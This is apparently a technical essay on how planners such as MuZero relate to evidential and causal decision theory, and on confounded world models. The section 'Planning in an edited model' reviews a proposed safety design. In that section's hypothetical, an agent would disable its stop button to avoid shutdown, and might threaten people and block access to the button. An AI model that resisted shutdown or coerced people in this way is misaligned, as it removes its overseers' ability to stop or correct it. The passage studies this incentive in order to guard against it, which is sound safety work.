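A planner can instead search over policies, which give an action for each situation that might arise. Fyksen (2024), in *Mitigating Overestimation in Stochastic Environments*, gives an example where this changes the first action. The first action can be A, which leads to state X or Y with equal probability, or B, which gives a reward of 3 and always leads to Y. In X, the reward is 20 for A and 0 for B, and in Y, it is 0 for A and 10 for B.

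| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 |
| A, then B | 5 |
| B, then A | 3 |
| B, then B | 13 |
| A, then A in state X or B in state Y | 15 |

A planner that searches over sequences covers only the first four plans, so it starts with B. A planner that searches over policies also covers the last plan, and it starts with A. Both use the same correct model. The example has no predictor and no hidden common cause, so the two planners differ for reasons unrelated to CDT and EDT.

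MuZero should lose less than a pure sequence planner because it searches again after each real observation and its value network learns from games in which the agent reacted to events. Fyksen also shows that relabelling the actions in each state could close the gap, by making a fixed sequence of labels equivalent to the best policy, but found no dependable way to learn the labels.

Other versions of MuZero change which actions the search considers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sampled MuZero searches over a sample of the possible actions when there are too many to list. *OptionZero* (2025) adds learned options, which are behaviours that last for several steps. These settings limit every decision rule in the same way, because the agent cannot choose an act that the search never proposes, whether its forecasts are causal or evidential.

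### Newcomb's problem in a MuZero tree

Suppose MuZero plays Newcomb's problem as a game with a single decision, and its reward is the money it wins. The search runs as follows:

1. The representation function turns the image of the two boxes into the root hidden state s⁰, before the search proposes any action.
2. One pass tries "one box". The dynamics function returns a predicted reward r₁ and a hidden state for the finished game, to which the value network gives a value of about zero.
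3. Another pass tries "both boxes" from the same s⁰ and gets a predicted reward r₂.
4. Backup stores r₁ and r₂ as the Q values of the two actions, and later passes favour the action with the higher value.

Both branches of the search start from s⁰, which encodes what the agent has observed. The agent has not seen inside the opaque box, so starting from the same s⁰ does not ensure that the box's contents are held fixed across branches, which CDT requires. The contents enter the calculation only through r₁ and r₂. If these are $900,000 and $101,000, they imply that the box is full with probability 90% on the first branch and 10% on the second, and the search never checks whether these probabilities match.

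The dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem compares the two acts once with the box full and once with it empty, so it needs four payoffs. MuZero's tree has no node for the box's contents and holds only two numbers, one for each act, averaged over full and empty boxes. The search therefore represents neither the dominance argument nor the argument for taking one box, and the code alone favours neither choice.

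The code affects how reliably the agent follows the higher forecast. Assume equal priors and a network that returns exactly the forecasts below. With r₁ = $900,000 and r₂ = $101,000, about 46 of 50 passes go through "one box". With the causal forecasts of $500,000 and $501,000, the 50 passes split evenly, and after 800 passes "both boxes" leads by only about 409 to 391.

The rescaling of Q causes this. The lowest value in the tree is zero, for positions after the game has ended, so the extra $1,000 is only 0.002 of the range between the lowest and highest values. At a temperature of T = 0.25, the agent would take both boxes about 54% of the time. An experimenter who saw it take one box could mistake it for an evidential agent, even though its forecasts are causal. Always taking the most visited action would remove this problem.

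### Agents inside the environment they model

MuZero's design treats the agent as separate from its environment. Everitt and colleagues call such models dualistic. In the models they call physicalistic, the agent is part of the environment, so its environment model μ covers its own future actions and a hidden state s. This state can include facts the agent does not know about itself, such as whether it carries the parasite in the kitten problem.

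The agent acts, receives an observation that carries some utility, and acts again until the end of a fixed lifetime. To predict the next observation, it needs a belief about s. Everitt and colleagues define three planners that form this belief from different information:

- **Action-evidential:** μ(s | history, next action)
- **Policy-evidential:** μ(s | history, policy from now until the end)
- **Causal:** μ(s | history)

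EDT has two sequential versions because an evidential agent can either treat its later actions as evidence about the present or ignore them until it is about to act. CDT has only one, because an action set by intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone.

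They wrote code for the three planners and ran it on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem with a contract | Doesn't sign; one box | Doesn't sign; one box | Signs; one box |
| Newcomb's problem with a chance to look | Doesn't look; one box | Doesn't look; one box | Indifferent to looking; both boxes |
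| Kitten and parasite | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten and parasite, with a doctor | Sees doctor; doesn't pet | No doctor; doesn't pet | Sees doctor; pets |

The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract then causes the predictor to expect it to take one box. The evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they see no reason to pay for the contract. They also refuse to look inside the opaque box, since they would take both boxes once they knew what it held.

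The two versions of EDT behave differently on the last problem. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten afterwards. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets and treats this plan as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten.

The definitions mostly prevent a policy-evidential agent from lowering its own estimate of the chance of rain by planning to do something out of character whenever it rains. The agent has to plan acts that it would still consider best when the time came, and once it was raining, it usually wouldn't consider the out-of-character act best.

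Each row of the table uses the same model throughout, so the different choices within a row are due to the planner alone. These differences depend on the model listing the hidden states separately. Everitt and colleagues show that summing the probabilities over all hidden states gives a new model with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for every action and observation. With this model, the evidential planners choose as before, but the causal planner now agrees with the action-evidential one, because an action can't be evidence about which hidden state is actual when there is only one.

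In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the original model treats the box's contents as a hidden state that is "full" with probability 50%. The merged model only records that taking one box yields the million 90% of the time, as if the environment drew the result at random after the agent chose. A causal planner that uses the merged model therefore takes one box.

MuZero's model has the merged form, with a single root state for each history and a single predicted reward for each action. Replacing "condition on the action" with "intervene on the action" in its search would change nothing. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which is randomness in the environment, and they knew of no general principle for making that choice.

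### Choice and chance

Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. A planner that averages over the gamble's outcomes values it at 0.5 and takes the sure payoff. A planner that takes the maximum over them values the gamble at 10 and gambles, because it treats the outcome as something it can choose, like its own actions.

Tree searches also account for opponents. In two-player games such as chess, MuZero's search converges on the minimax value, the best result the agent can guarantee against an opponent trying to minimize it.

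A developer who gave the opaque box its own node in the tree would have to pick one of these treatments. The table below applies each one to Newcomb's problem, again assuming that the predictor is 90% accurate and that half of people take one box and half take both.

| Treatment of the box's contents | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with the same probabilities for both acts | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
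| Chance, with probabilities conditional on the act | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| A choice made by the agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| A choice made by an opponent | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes |

CDT gives the first row and EDT the second. The other two rows are mistakes about who controls the contents, but they lead to the same choice as CDT, so the substitution test excludes planners that make these mistakes.

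### Stochastic MuZero

The 2019 version of MuZero had no chance branches, and its developers left random transitions to future work. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a search over both the agent's actions and a set of learned codes for the environment's possible responses. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou and colleagues, 2022) then introduced Stochastic MuZero, which divides each step of the environment into two parts.

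Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post also titled *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, explains the division with backgammon. After a player moves and before the opponent rolls the dice, the board is in an afterstate. The player's action determines the afterstate, and the dice then determine the next state. The model has a function for each part of the process:

- The afterstate dynamics function φ takes a state and an action, and returns the afterstate.
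- The afterstate prediction function ψ takes the afterstate, and returns its value and a probability for each chance outcome.
- The dynamics function g takes the afterstate and one chance outcome, and returns the next state.

The representation function h and the prediction function f carry over from the original MuZero. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where the environment responds. At a decision node, the search takes the action with the highest selection score, as in the original. At a chance node, it samples an outcome using the probabilities from ψ.

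In *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which carries DeepMind's copyright, the function that picks the next branch first checks whether the current node is a chance node. If it is, the function samples an outcome. Otherwise, it takes the branch with the highest score. In the gamble, this code follows the winning outcome in about 5% of passes, and the average value settles near 0.5. If a developer deleted the check, the search would choose dice outcomes by score too. Given enough passes, it would reach the winning outcome and keep returning to it because of its high value. The average for the gamble would then climb towards 10, even though the networks had not changed.

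Training determines what the chance nodes contain. An encoder network assigns the actual next observation one of a fixed number of codes, 32 in DeepMind's experiments, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. Schrittwieser reports that the learned distribution narrowed to a single outcome for Go, where nothing is random, and had 21 outcomes for backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

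Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as the original MuZero. In backgammon, it used a much smaller search to beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong program that examines several million positions per move. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it averaged about 510,000 points, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022). Schrittwieser reports that it strongly outperformed the original at this game.

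*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the original MuZero as strongest in deterministic or nearly deterministic settings. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a relative of Stochastic MuZero that also alternates decision and chance nodes. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that chance nodes add branches, so a search of a given size cannot look as far ahead. But they can correct a kind of confounding in models that learn from the agent's own play.

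Chance nodes do not settle Newcomb's problem, because the search code allows outcome probabilities to depend on the action, and the trained network ψ determines whether they do. In Stochastic MuZero, chance always follows the action, so the contents of the opaque box would appear as an outcome drawn after the agent had chosen. The network computes the probabilities from the afterstate, which depends on the action. If ψ returns 90% for "full" after the agent takes one box and 10% after it takes both, the search takes one box. If ψ returns 50% in each case, the search assigns the higher value to taking both.

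### Conditioning on success

MuZero's search proposes an action and gets a predicted return. Planners in some other methods do the reverse, specifying a high return and getting the action that usually goes with it.

Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviewed the theory behind one family of such methods. They add a variable O to each step, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal", with probability

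P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

where r is the reward. To keep this at or below 1, one can subtract a constant from every reward, which does not affect the comparison between actions. The method then assumes that O = 1 at every step and infers which actions the agent probably took. Each course of events gets a weight equal to its ordinary probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic environment, the course of events with the highest reward comes out as the most probable, as one would want. In a random environment, the value of an action becomes

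Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and V is its value. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is improbable. The gamble from the previous example gets a value of log(0.05 × e¹⁰ + 0.95 × e⁰) ≈ 7.0, against 1 for the sure payoff. Actions have probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so the agent gambles more than 99% of the time.

An agent that assumes it will succeed distorts its beliefs about luck as well as about its own actions. Given success, it puts the gamble's chance of paying off at 99.9% instead of 5%. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can influence the environment's dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

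His remedy is to fix the transition probabilities at their true values and infer only the policy. The value then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

and the gamble scores 0.5. The agent now takes the sure payoff about 62% of the time. It still gambles sometimes, because this family of methods rewards some randomness in behaviour, and a developer can reduce the randomness by lowering a temperature setting. The model of the gamble is the same in both calculations. The difference lies in which probabilities the inference procedure may revise.

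*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) examined a simpler method that was then popular. A network such as Decision Transformer is trained on stored episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the return obtained over the rest of the episode. To use it, a developer supplies a high target return, and the agent takes the predicted action.

Suppose the stored episodes contain both the gamble and the sure payoff. Every episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a network that conditions on a return of 10 predicts the gamble with certainty. The agent gambles every time and earns 0.5 on average, half the sure payoff. More data or a larger network cannot help, because the prediction is already correct.

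EDT conditions on the act and compares the expected returns, 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for the sure payoff, so it recommends the sure payoff, as does CDT. The return-conditioned agent conditions on the result and infers the act, which neither theory recommends, so this is not a case of EDT going wrong.

In Paster and colleagues' example, an agent can do poorly even with a modest target. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, one of which sometimes yields 1 but averages −2.5. The three actions appear equally often in the stored episodes. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third that gamble. An agent with a target of 1 chooses actions in these proportions and earns −0.17 on average.

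Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. An episode's return usually fails this condition because a high return suggests good luck, but an average return over similar behaviour can satisfy it.

The method, ESPER, therefore sorts episodes into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and a second is trained to predict the environment's next state from them. Training penalizes the first network when its clusters improve the second's predictions, which reduces the information about luck in the clusters. The agent then conditions on a cluster's average return. In the example with the 5% gamble, the gambling cluster would average 0.5 and the safe cluster 1, so conditioning on the highest available average would produce the safe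 action.

Paster and colleagues tested the method on their gambling problem, on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and on 2048, with scores scaled so that 1 was the best possible average. Conditioning on returns scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, while ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. They also note that the flaw had attracted little attention because most standard tests at the time, including Atari, were deterministic or nearly so, which meant an agent could repeat a lucky sequence and get the same result.

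### Planning in an edited model

A developer can also insert a step between learning and planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes agents that learn a model of the real world, make an altered copy of it, find the best policy in the copy, and carry out that policy's next action in reality. Holtman calls the two settings the learning world and the planning world. He intends the design as a safety measure for hypothetical future systems with general intelligence.

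One of these agents has a stop button. Pressing it stops the agent in reality but has no effect in the planning world. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 100 steps and predicts a 50% chance that someone will press the button after step 10. It could use 5 steps to disable the button.

| Planning model | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate copy of the learned model | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 | 95 |
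| Copy in which the button does nothing | 100 | 95 |

The learned predictions are the same in both rows, but the agent disables the button only if it plans with the accurate copy. Holtman applies the same idea to the length of plans. An agent whose planning world ends after N steps has no reason to start projects whose benefits come only after that, even though it will keep acting in the real world for much longer.

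Holtman argues that the agent maximises its reward function only in the planning world, so the objection that an agent with a goal will eventually see the stop button as an obstacle confuses the two worlds. One could still describe the agent's real behaviour as maximising a reward invented for doing exactly what it does, but such a reward can make any behaviour look rational. The relabelling objection to decision rules depends on the same freedom to invent a reward.

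The edit removes only the direct incentive. Holtman gives the example of a paperclip-making agent whose model accurately predicts people's reactions. The agent might find that threatening people increases production, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. An error in the learned model could also make a harmful act look harmless, and random exploration could damage the button.

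The do-operator is a simple edit of this kind to a causal model. Holtman uses the same mathematics but avoids the do notation, which does not suit more complicated changes. If a model represented the contents of Newcomb's opaque box separately from the agent's choice, a developer could therefore make the planner follow CDT by editing the model before each search.

MuZero doesn't offer that option as it stands. Holtman's agents have states that a programmer can read, including a function that reports whether someone has pressed the button. MuZero's hidden states are blocks of numbers with no assigned meaning, so a developer would not know which of them to change to fix the contents of a box or disconnect a button. Even the limit on planning length is harder to impose, because if a developer stopped MuZero's search after N steps, the value network would still add its estimate of all later reward.

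## Models learned from the agent's own experience

MuZero trains its model on actions it took, and uses the model to predict the results of actions its planner proposes. If the past actions depended on information the model doesn't receive, its predictions can be wrong for the proposed actions. Danilo Rezende, Ivo Danihelka and colleagues analysed this problem in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and gave MuZero's model as an example of one at risk.

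### Observations that the model never receives

Rezende and colleagues call a model partial if it predicts the future without receiving or generating every observation along the way. Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero model fits this description because it receives no observations after the root of the search tree.

By the third action in a stretch of play, the agent that produced the training data had seen two more screens, which are missing from the model's inputs. Those screens are confounders because they influenced the action and carry information about later rewards, but the model doesn't receive them. Rezende and colleagues state the general rule that any information about the environment that the policy uses and the model lacks confounds that model.

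The problem does not affect the first action after the root, because the representation function receives the same observations the agent had when it chose that action. It also does not arise in deterministic environments, where the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows, so an action gives no further information about what the agent saw. Chess and Go are deterministic, and Atari nearly is.

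### Two values for one hug

The paper's main example is a small problem called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 50%. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly, and 0 for running away.

Let s₀ be the start, a₀ the visit to the forest, s₁ the bear, a₁ the hug or the escape, and r₂ the reward. The model receives s₀, a₀ and a₁, but not s₁. In the agent's records, the bear, the action and the reward occur together with probability

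P(s₁, a₁, r₂ | s₀, a₀) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

where π is the behaviour policy. A model that learns what followed "visit the forest, then hug" learns only from the visits that ended in a hug. Bayes' rule gives the share of each bear among them:

P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ Σ P(s′ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s′), where the sum runs over both bears s′

The model therefore learns the association

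P(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) P(r₂ | s₁, a₁), summed over both bears s₁

To get the effect of a hug, the do-operator deletes the factor π(a₁ | s₁) from the joint probability, which leaves the bears at their original odds:

P(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) P(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

The expected reward of do(hug) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The recorded association between hugging and reward depends on how the agent used to behave. If it always hugged teddies and always ran from grizzlies, every recorded hug was of a teddy, so the learned value of hugging is 1, which is the correct average for those records. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical case with the same structure, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people more likely to be healthy.

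A second version of the problem, AvoidFuzzyBear, lets the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Going to the forest earns 0.5 on average even if the agent handles both bears correctly, so the agent should stay at home.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that the agent used to hug 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies. Its visits to the forest then divide as follows:

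| | Teddy | Grizzly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hugged | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent ran | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Teddies account for 90% of the hugs, so the learned value of hugging is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. This is higher than the 0.6 for staying at home, so a planner that picks the highest forecast goes to the forest. If the planner searches again after seeing the bear, as MuZero does, the new root state includes the bear and the agent can run from a grizzly. The agent earns 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than at home.

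The mistake occurs whenever teddies make up more than about 73% of past hugs. Practice makes it worse, because as the agent gets better at telling bears apart, hugging looks even more rewarding in its records.

### Giving the model the agent's intention

One remedy is to collect data with a policy that ignores the bear, for example by acting at random. Rezende and colleagues reject this for complex environments, where random behaviour would take an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. They propose to give the model a variable z that lies between the agent's state and its action. Statisticians call such a variable a backdoor, and it allows them to compute an effect from observed data:

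P(r | do(a)) = Σ P(z) P(r | z, a), summed over the values of z

This works because the agent's state influences the action only through z, so among cases with the same z, the action carries no further information about the bear. A variable like this may be hard to find in medicine or economics, but the developers of an agent wrote its code, so they can record any quantity it computes between its state and its action.

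The intended action is a simple choice for z. Agents in training often explore, which means that a random action occasionally replaces the one their policy selected. Suppose that the 90% and 10% in the illustration describe what the agent intended, and that exploration is rare. The repaired model then learns:

| Intended action | Probability | Share of teddies | Value of hugging | Value of running |
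|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 50% | 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 50% | 10% | −0.35 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of intention scores 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is the correct effect. Hugging only when the planner would have intended to scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. The forest is worth less than 0.6 under either policy, so the agent stays at home.

In a tree search, the intended action becomes a chance node, so the search samples an intention from the model's forecast before choosing the action. MuZero needs few changes to do this because its policy prior already predicts which action the agent will select. Rezende and colleagues reused the policy prior network to forecast the intention.

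They discuss several other choices for z:

| Variable given to the model | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's whole internal state | Contains the most information about the future | Hard to predict, slow to simulate, and full of irrelevant detail |
| The policy's probabilities for each action | Informative if different situations produce different probabilities | A list of continuous numbers, so harder to forecast than a single action |
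| The intended action | Few possible values, so the search tree stays small | Uninformative if the policy is random |
| The number of a cluster of similar observations | The developer sets how many values there are | Can leave some confounding if the clusters are too coarse |
| Nothing | No extra work | Correct only if past actions did not depend on the agent's state |

Every version needs exploration, because otherwise the agent would never hug a bear it planned to run from, so the model could not learn the −0.35 in the table above.

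The repair also limits what the planner can evaluate. A model that receives only intentions can evaluate the policy "hug when you intend to hug" but not "hug if the bear is a teddy", which is why the forest scores 0.425 above instead of 0.5. To evaluate a policy that uses other information, the agent has to collect new data and retrain the model. A model that generates each complete observation and uses it as its next input can evaluate any policy, but it is slow, and its search tree branches far more. The repair protects forecasts only against changes in the agent's policy. Rezende and colleagues left other changes to the environment for later work.

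### Tests of the repair

The first tests involved no training. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated what a perfectly trained model would learn from each. With the repaired model, the value of the best plan was always at least as high as that of the policy that supplied the data, and the agent could always achieve it in reality. The ordinary model became more overoptimistic as the policy improved. When the policy was bad, the model was too pessimistic and less useful to the planner for finding a better one. In AvoidFuzzyBear, an agent planning with the repaired model stayed at home whichever policy supplied the data, while the ordinary model's forecasts varied and led the agent into the forest.

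They also started from the best policy and added exploration. Let ε be the share of actions drawn at random, half of which are hugs. The formula above gives hugging a value of 1 − 0.75ε under the ordinary model. That value falls below 0.6 only when more than 53% of actions are random, so a normal amount of exploration does not remove the error.

The next tests used trained models. One planner was expectimax, an exhaustive search that averages over chance nodes and takes the best action at decision nodes. A search of depth 3 is enough to cover AvoidFuzzyBear, which consists of a decision, a chance event and a second decision. Only the ordinary model failed, and the planner using it consistently chose the forest.

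In another test, the agent learned a policy from experience simulated inside the model. The data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and made the right choice there with probability 0.9, as in the illustration. Over 50 runs, the agent earned an average reward below 0.6 with the ordinary model, although the model predicted more than 0.6. With the repaired model, it earned the full 0.6, as predicted.

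MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, was a harder test. All models learned from games played by the same previously trained policy, so differences in exploration could not affect the comparison. Agents earned visibly less reward when planning with the ordinary model than with the repaired one, both with expectimax and with a MuZero-style tree search. With the repaired model, the MuZero-style search found a much better policy than the one that generated the training games.

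The last experiment used a three-dimensional maze in which food appeared at random on the left or the right. Each model generated a continuation from three real frames, none of which showed the food. An unbiased model should show the agent finding food about half the time. The repaired model did, but the ordinary model showed food too often because the trained agent usually walked towards it. Later in training, as the agent's choices became almost deterministic, the repaired model also began to show food too often. Rezende and colleagues say that continued exploration can prevent this.

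### Why MuZero suffered less than expected

MuZero's search did surprisingly well in these random environments, even with the ordinary model. Rezende and colleagues inspected its search trees in AvoidFuzzyBear and found four reasons.

The value estimate after the first action is correct, since nothing confounds that action. In the illustration, the value network would value the forest at about 0.425, the average that the old behaviour earned there. This makes the search less likely to go further down that branch.

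The policy prior also discourages visiting the forest if that is not the most probable first action. Rezende and colleagues note that MuZero has less trouble when teddies are rarer than grizzlies. In their main test of MuZero-style search, they set the probability of a teddy to 55%.

Averaging over passes also protects the agent for a while, because the correct estimate keeps a substantial weight in Q until there have been many passes. Suppose nine passes go through the forest. One stops there and returns 0.425, five continue to hugging and return 0.85, and three continue to running and return 0. The mean is 0.52, so staying at home still looks better. If six passes had continued to hugging and two to running, the mean would be 0.61 and the forest would look better.

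Chance nodes also help, even if the model ignores their outcomes, because the search becomes shallower and relies more on the correct first estimate.

In all four cases, the agent does better because it relies less on the confounded forecasts. More thorough planning removes this protection. Expectimax, for example, went wrong with the ordinary model at every depth of 3 or more. The error comes from the training data, but the developers affect its size when they set the number of passes.

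Stochastic MuZero, which appeared two years later, may partly fix this problem. If its learned codes differ for the teddy and the grizzly, the model's inputs now identify the bear. But the number of codes is fixed, and Rezende and colleagues warn that, in a similar scheme, a realistic number of categories may not capture everything in an image that the policy responds to.

### Related results since 2020

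In *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, Li, Park and Levine (2025) derived exact limits for the same bias in agents without a world model. These agents learn the value of short sequences of actions from records in which the agent being recorded reacted to events along the way. A sequence may have led to good results only because that agent chose its later actions after seeing that things were going well.

Li and colleagues measure the problem by comparing the states in the records with the states that would result from replaying the same actions blindly. Let ε be the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two, h the length of the sequences and γ the discount factor. If an agent copies sequences as often as they occur in the data, the error in its estimated value is at most

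γε ÷ [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γʰ)]

and in some environments it reaches this limit. With γ = 0.99, sequences of five actions and ε = 1%, the limit is about 17 on a scale where the highest possible value is 100. An environment is sure to meet the 1% condition if it departs from a deterministic rule less than about once in 1,200 steps.

An agent that searches for the best action sequence needs a stricter condition that holds for each sequence separately. Otherwise it may prefer sequences that succeeded through luck, and the loss can be large even if ε is small on average. The agent can reduce this loss by carrying out only the first action and then choosing again, as MuZero does. Li and colleagues prove that this works well if, within each source of data, results do not vary much once the state and first action are known. FuzzyBear fails this condition because a visit to the forest can end with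 1 or −0.5. In Li and colleagues' experiments with five-action sequences, carrying out only the first action raised the success rate in a large maze from 48% to 80% but made little difference on the other five tasks.

Other work casts some doubt on the assumption that the first action is safe. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward. A trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple, so its location soon reveals which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal. When added ice pushed agents from one path to the other, they performed worse because they could no longer tell which goal was correct.

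The agent's own policy creates this correlation between location and goal, which Suau and colleagues call policy confounding. Their agents had no world model, but MuZero's representation function could discard a signal in the same way. Even forecasts for the first action would then lack relevant information. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier studies with evidence of the effect.

The problem also arises in agents built from several language-model components. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) explains that hidden factors can influence both a component's choice of action and the later results, so a model can predict observations accurately but still get the effects of actions wrong. It proposes passing each action's effect through an explicit causal graph of the components.

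These repairs require knowledge of the agent's structure. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) estimate rewards when an unobservable context influenced the recorded actions. They use proxies, which are observed variables that carry information about the context. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) instead look for a policy that does well in the worst environment consistent with the data, and test this approach on twelve Atari games with added confounding.

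### Evidential choice or plain error?

The 0.85 in the illustration comes from EDT's formula. Apart from notation, the two formulas for FuzzyBear are those that Everitt and colleagues give for EDT and CDT, with the bear as the hidden state. The four probabilities in the illustration also match those of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. These similarities suggest, but do not establish, that an agent with a confounded model follows EDT.

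In AvoidFuzzyBear, an EDT agent at home can only go to the forest or stay, and it cannot yet hug the bear. Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, and going to the forest is no evidence about the bear. It expects either to hug a teddy for a reward of 1 or to run from a grizzly for a reward of 0, so it values the forest at 0.5 and stays at home.

The policy-evidential agent also treats its later plans as evidence. Suppose it models itself on its old behaviour and considers a plan to hug whatever it meets. Its future self will see the bear before acting, and under the old behaviour a hug usually meant a teddy. Given this plan, the agent therefore considers a teddy 90% likely, and the plan scores 0.85, the same as under the confounded model. But Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still consider best when it came to act,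 and it would rather run from a grizzly. This leaves the plan to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which fits the old behaviour equally well with either bear. The probability of a teddy therefore stays at 50% and the plan scores 0.5, so this agent also stays at home.

The agent might instead be able to commit itself, for example by switching on a mechanism that makes it hug any bear. The hug would then result from the mechanism and not from the sight of a teddy, so it would not be evidence about the bear. An EDT agent that understood this would value the plan at 0.25, as a CDT agent would.

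| How the agent evaluates the forest | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, best fixed sequence | 0.85 | Forest |
| EDT, next action as evidence | 0.50 | Home |
| EDT, consistent plan as evidence | 0.50 | Home |
| CDT, free to react to the bear | 0.50 | Home |
| EDT or CDT, committed to hugging | 0.25 | Home |

An agent that goes to the forest is therefore making a mistake by the standards of both theories, and its own results would show this. In Newcomb's problem, agents that take one box because they forecast $900,000 do receive that much on average. But agents that go to the forest because they forecast 0.85 receive 0.5 if they react to the bear and 0.25 if they hug it regardless.

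A defender of the evidential label could correctly reply that Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT assigns a value to any proposition, including "I visit the forest and hug the bear", and that 0.85 is the right value for this one as long as the old behaviour continues. But while the agent is still at home, it cannot choose to make that proposition true, so the planner is wrong to treat it as an option.

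The choice thus depends on both the planner and the model. With the same networks, a planner that looked only one action ahead would compare 0.425 with 0.6 and stay at home. Replacing the planner therefore changes the choice, but it does not switch the agent between EDT and CDT, because both theories recommend staying at home.

### The tickle defence

The backdoor repair closely resembles the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains a tickle as a reliable signal of the hidden state that the agent can notice in itself. Someone who feels a tickle exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box learns nothing more about the box from their own choice. In symbols, where S is the hidden state, A the act and T the tickle:

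P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

The variable z in the repair satisfies the same equation. In the illustration, if the agent intends to hug, there is a 90% probability that it has met a teddy, whether it then hugs or exploration makes it run. Once the model takes the intention as an input, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same forecast, so EDT and CDT agree.

People do not always have such a signal, so Ellery Eells relied on a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. In the kitten problem, the parasite would have to influence the agent's choice through fondness for cats. An agent that notices its fondness already has evidence that it is infected, and petting the kitten gives it no further evidence.

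Jeffrey's version relies on the agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation. Huttegger considers Brian Skyrms's objection to this more serious than the usual complaints about the defence's assumptions. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent leans further towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, an undecided agent starts to lean towards one box. As it becomes surer of its choice, the choice provides less evidence and makes less difference to the probability of the million. Once that difference falls to 0.1 percentage points, it is worth exactly the extra $1,000, and the agent stops changing its mind.

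At that point the agent is still almost certain to take one box. Suppose the difference is 80 percentage points when the agent is undecided and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of taking both boxes. Deliberation then ends with the agent about 99.97% sure of taking one box. The agent settles on both boxes only if it was nearly certain of taking both from the start.

Huttegger replaces one assumption that Eells, Jeffrey and Skyrms share, and finds plausible models of deliberation in which EDT comes to recommend taking both boxes. He describes the result as modest. The theories can still conflict when an agent expects to carry out its decisions imperfectly.

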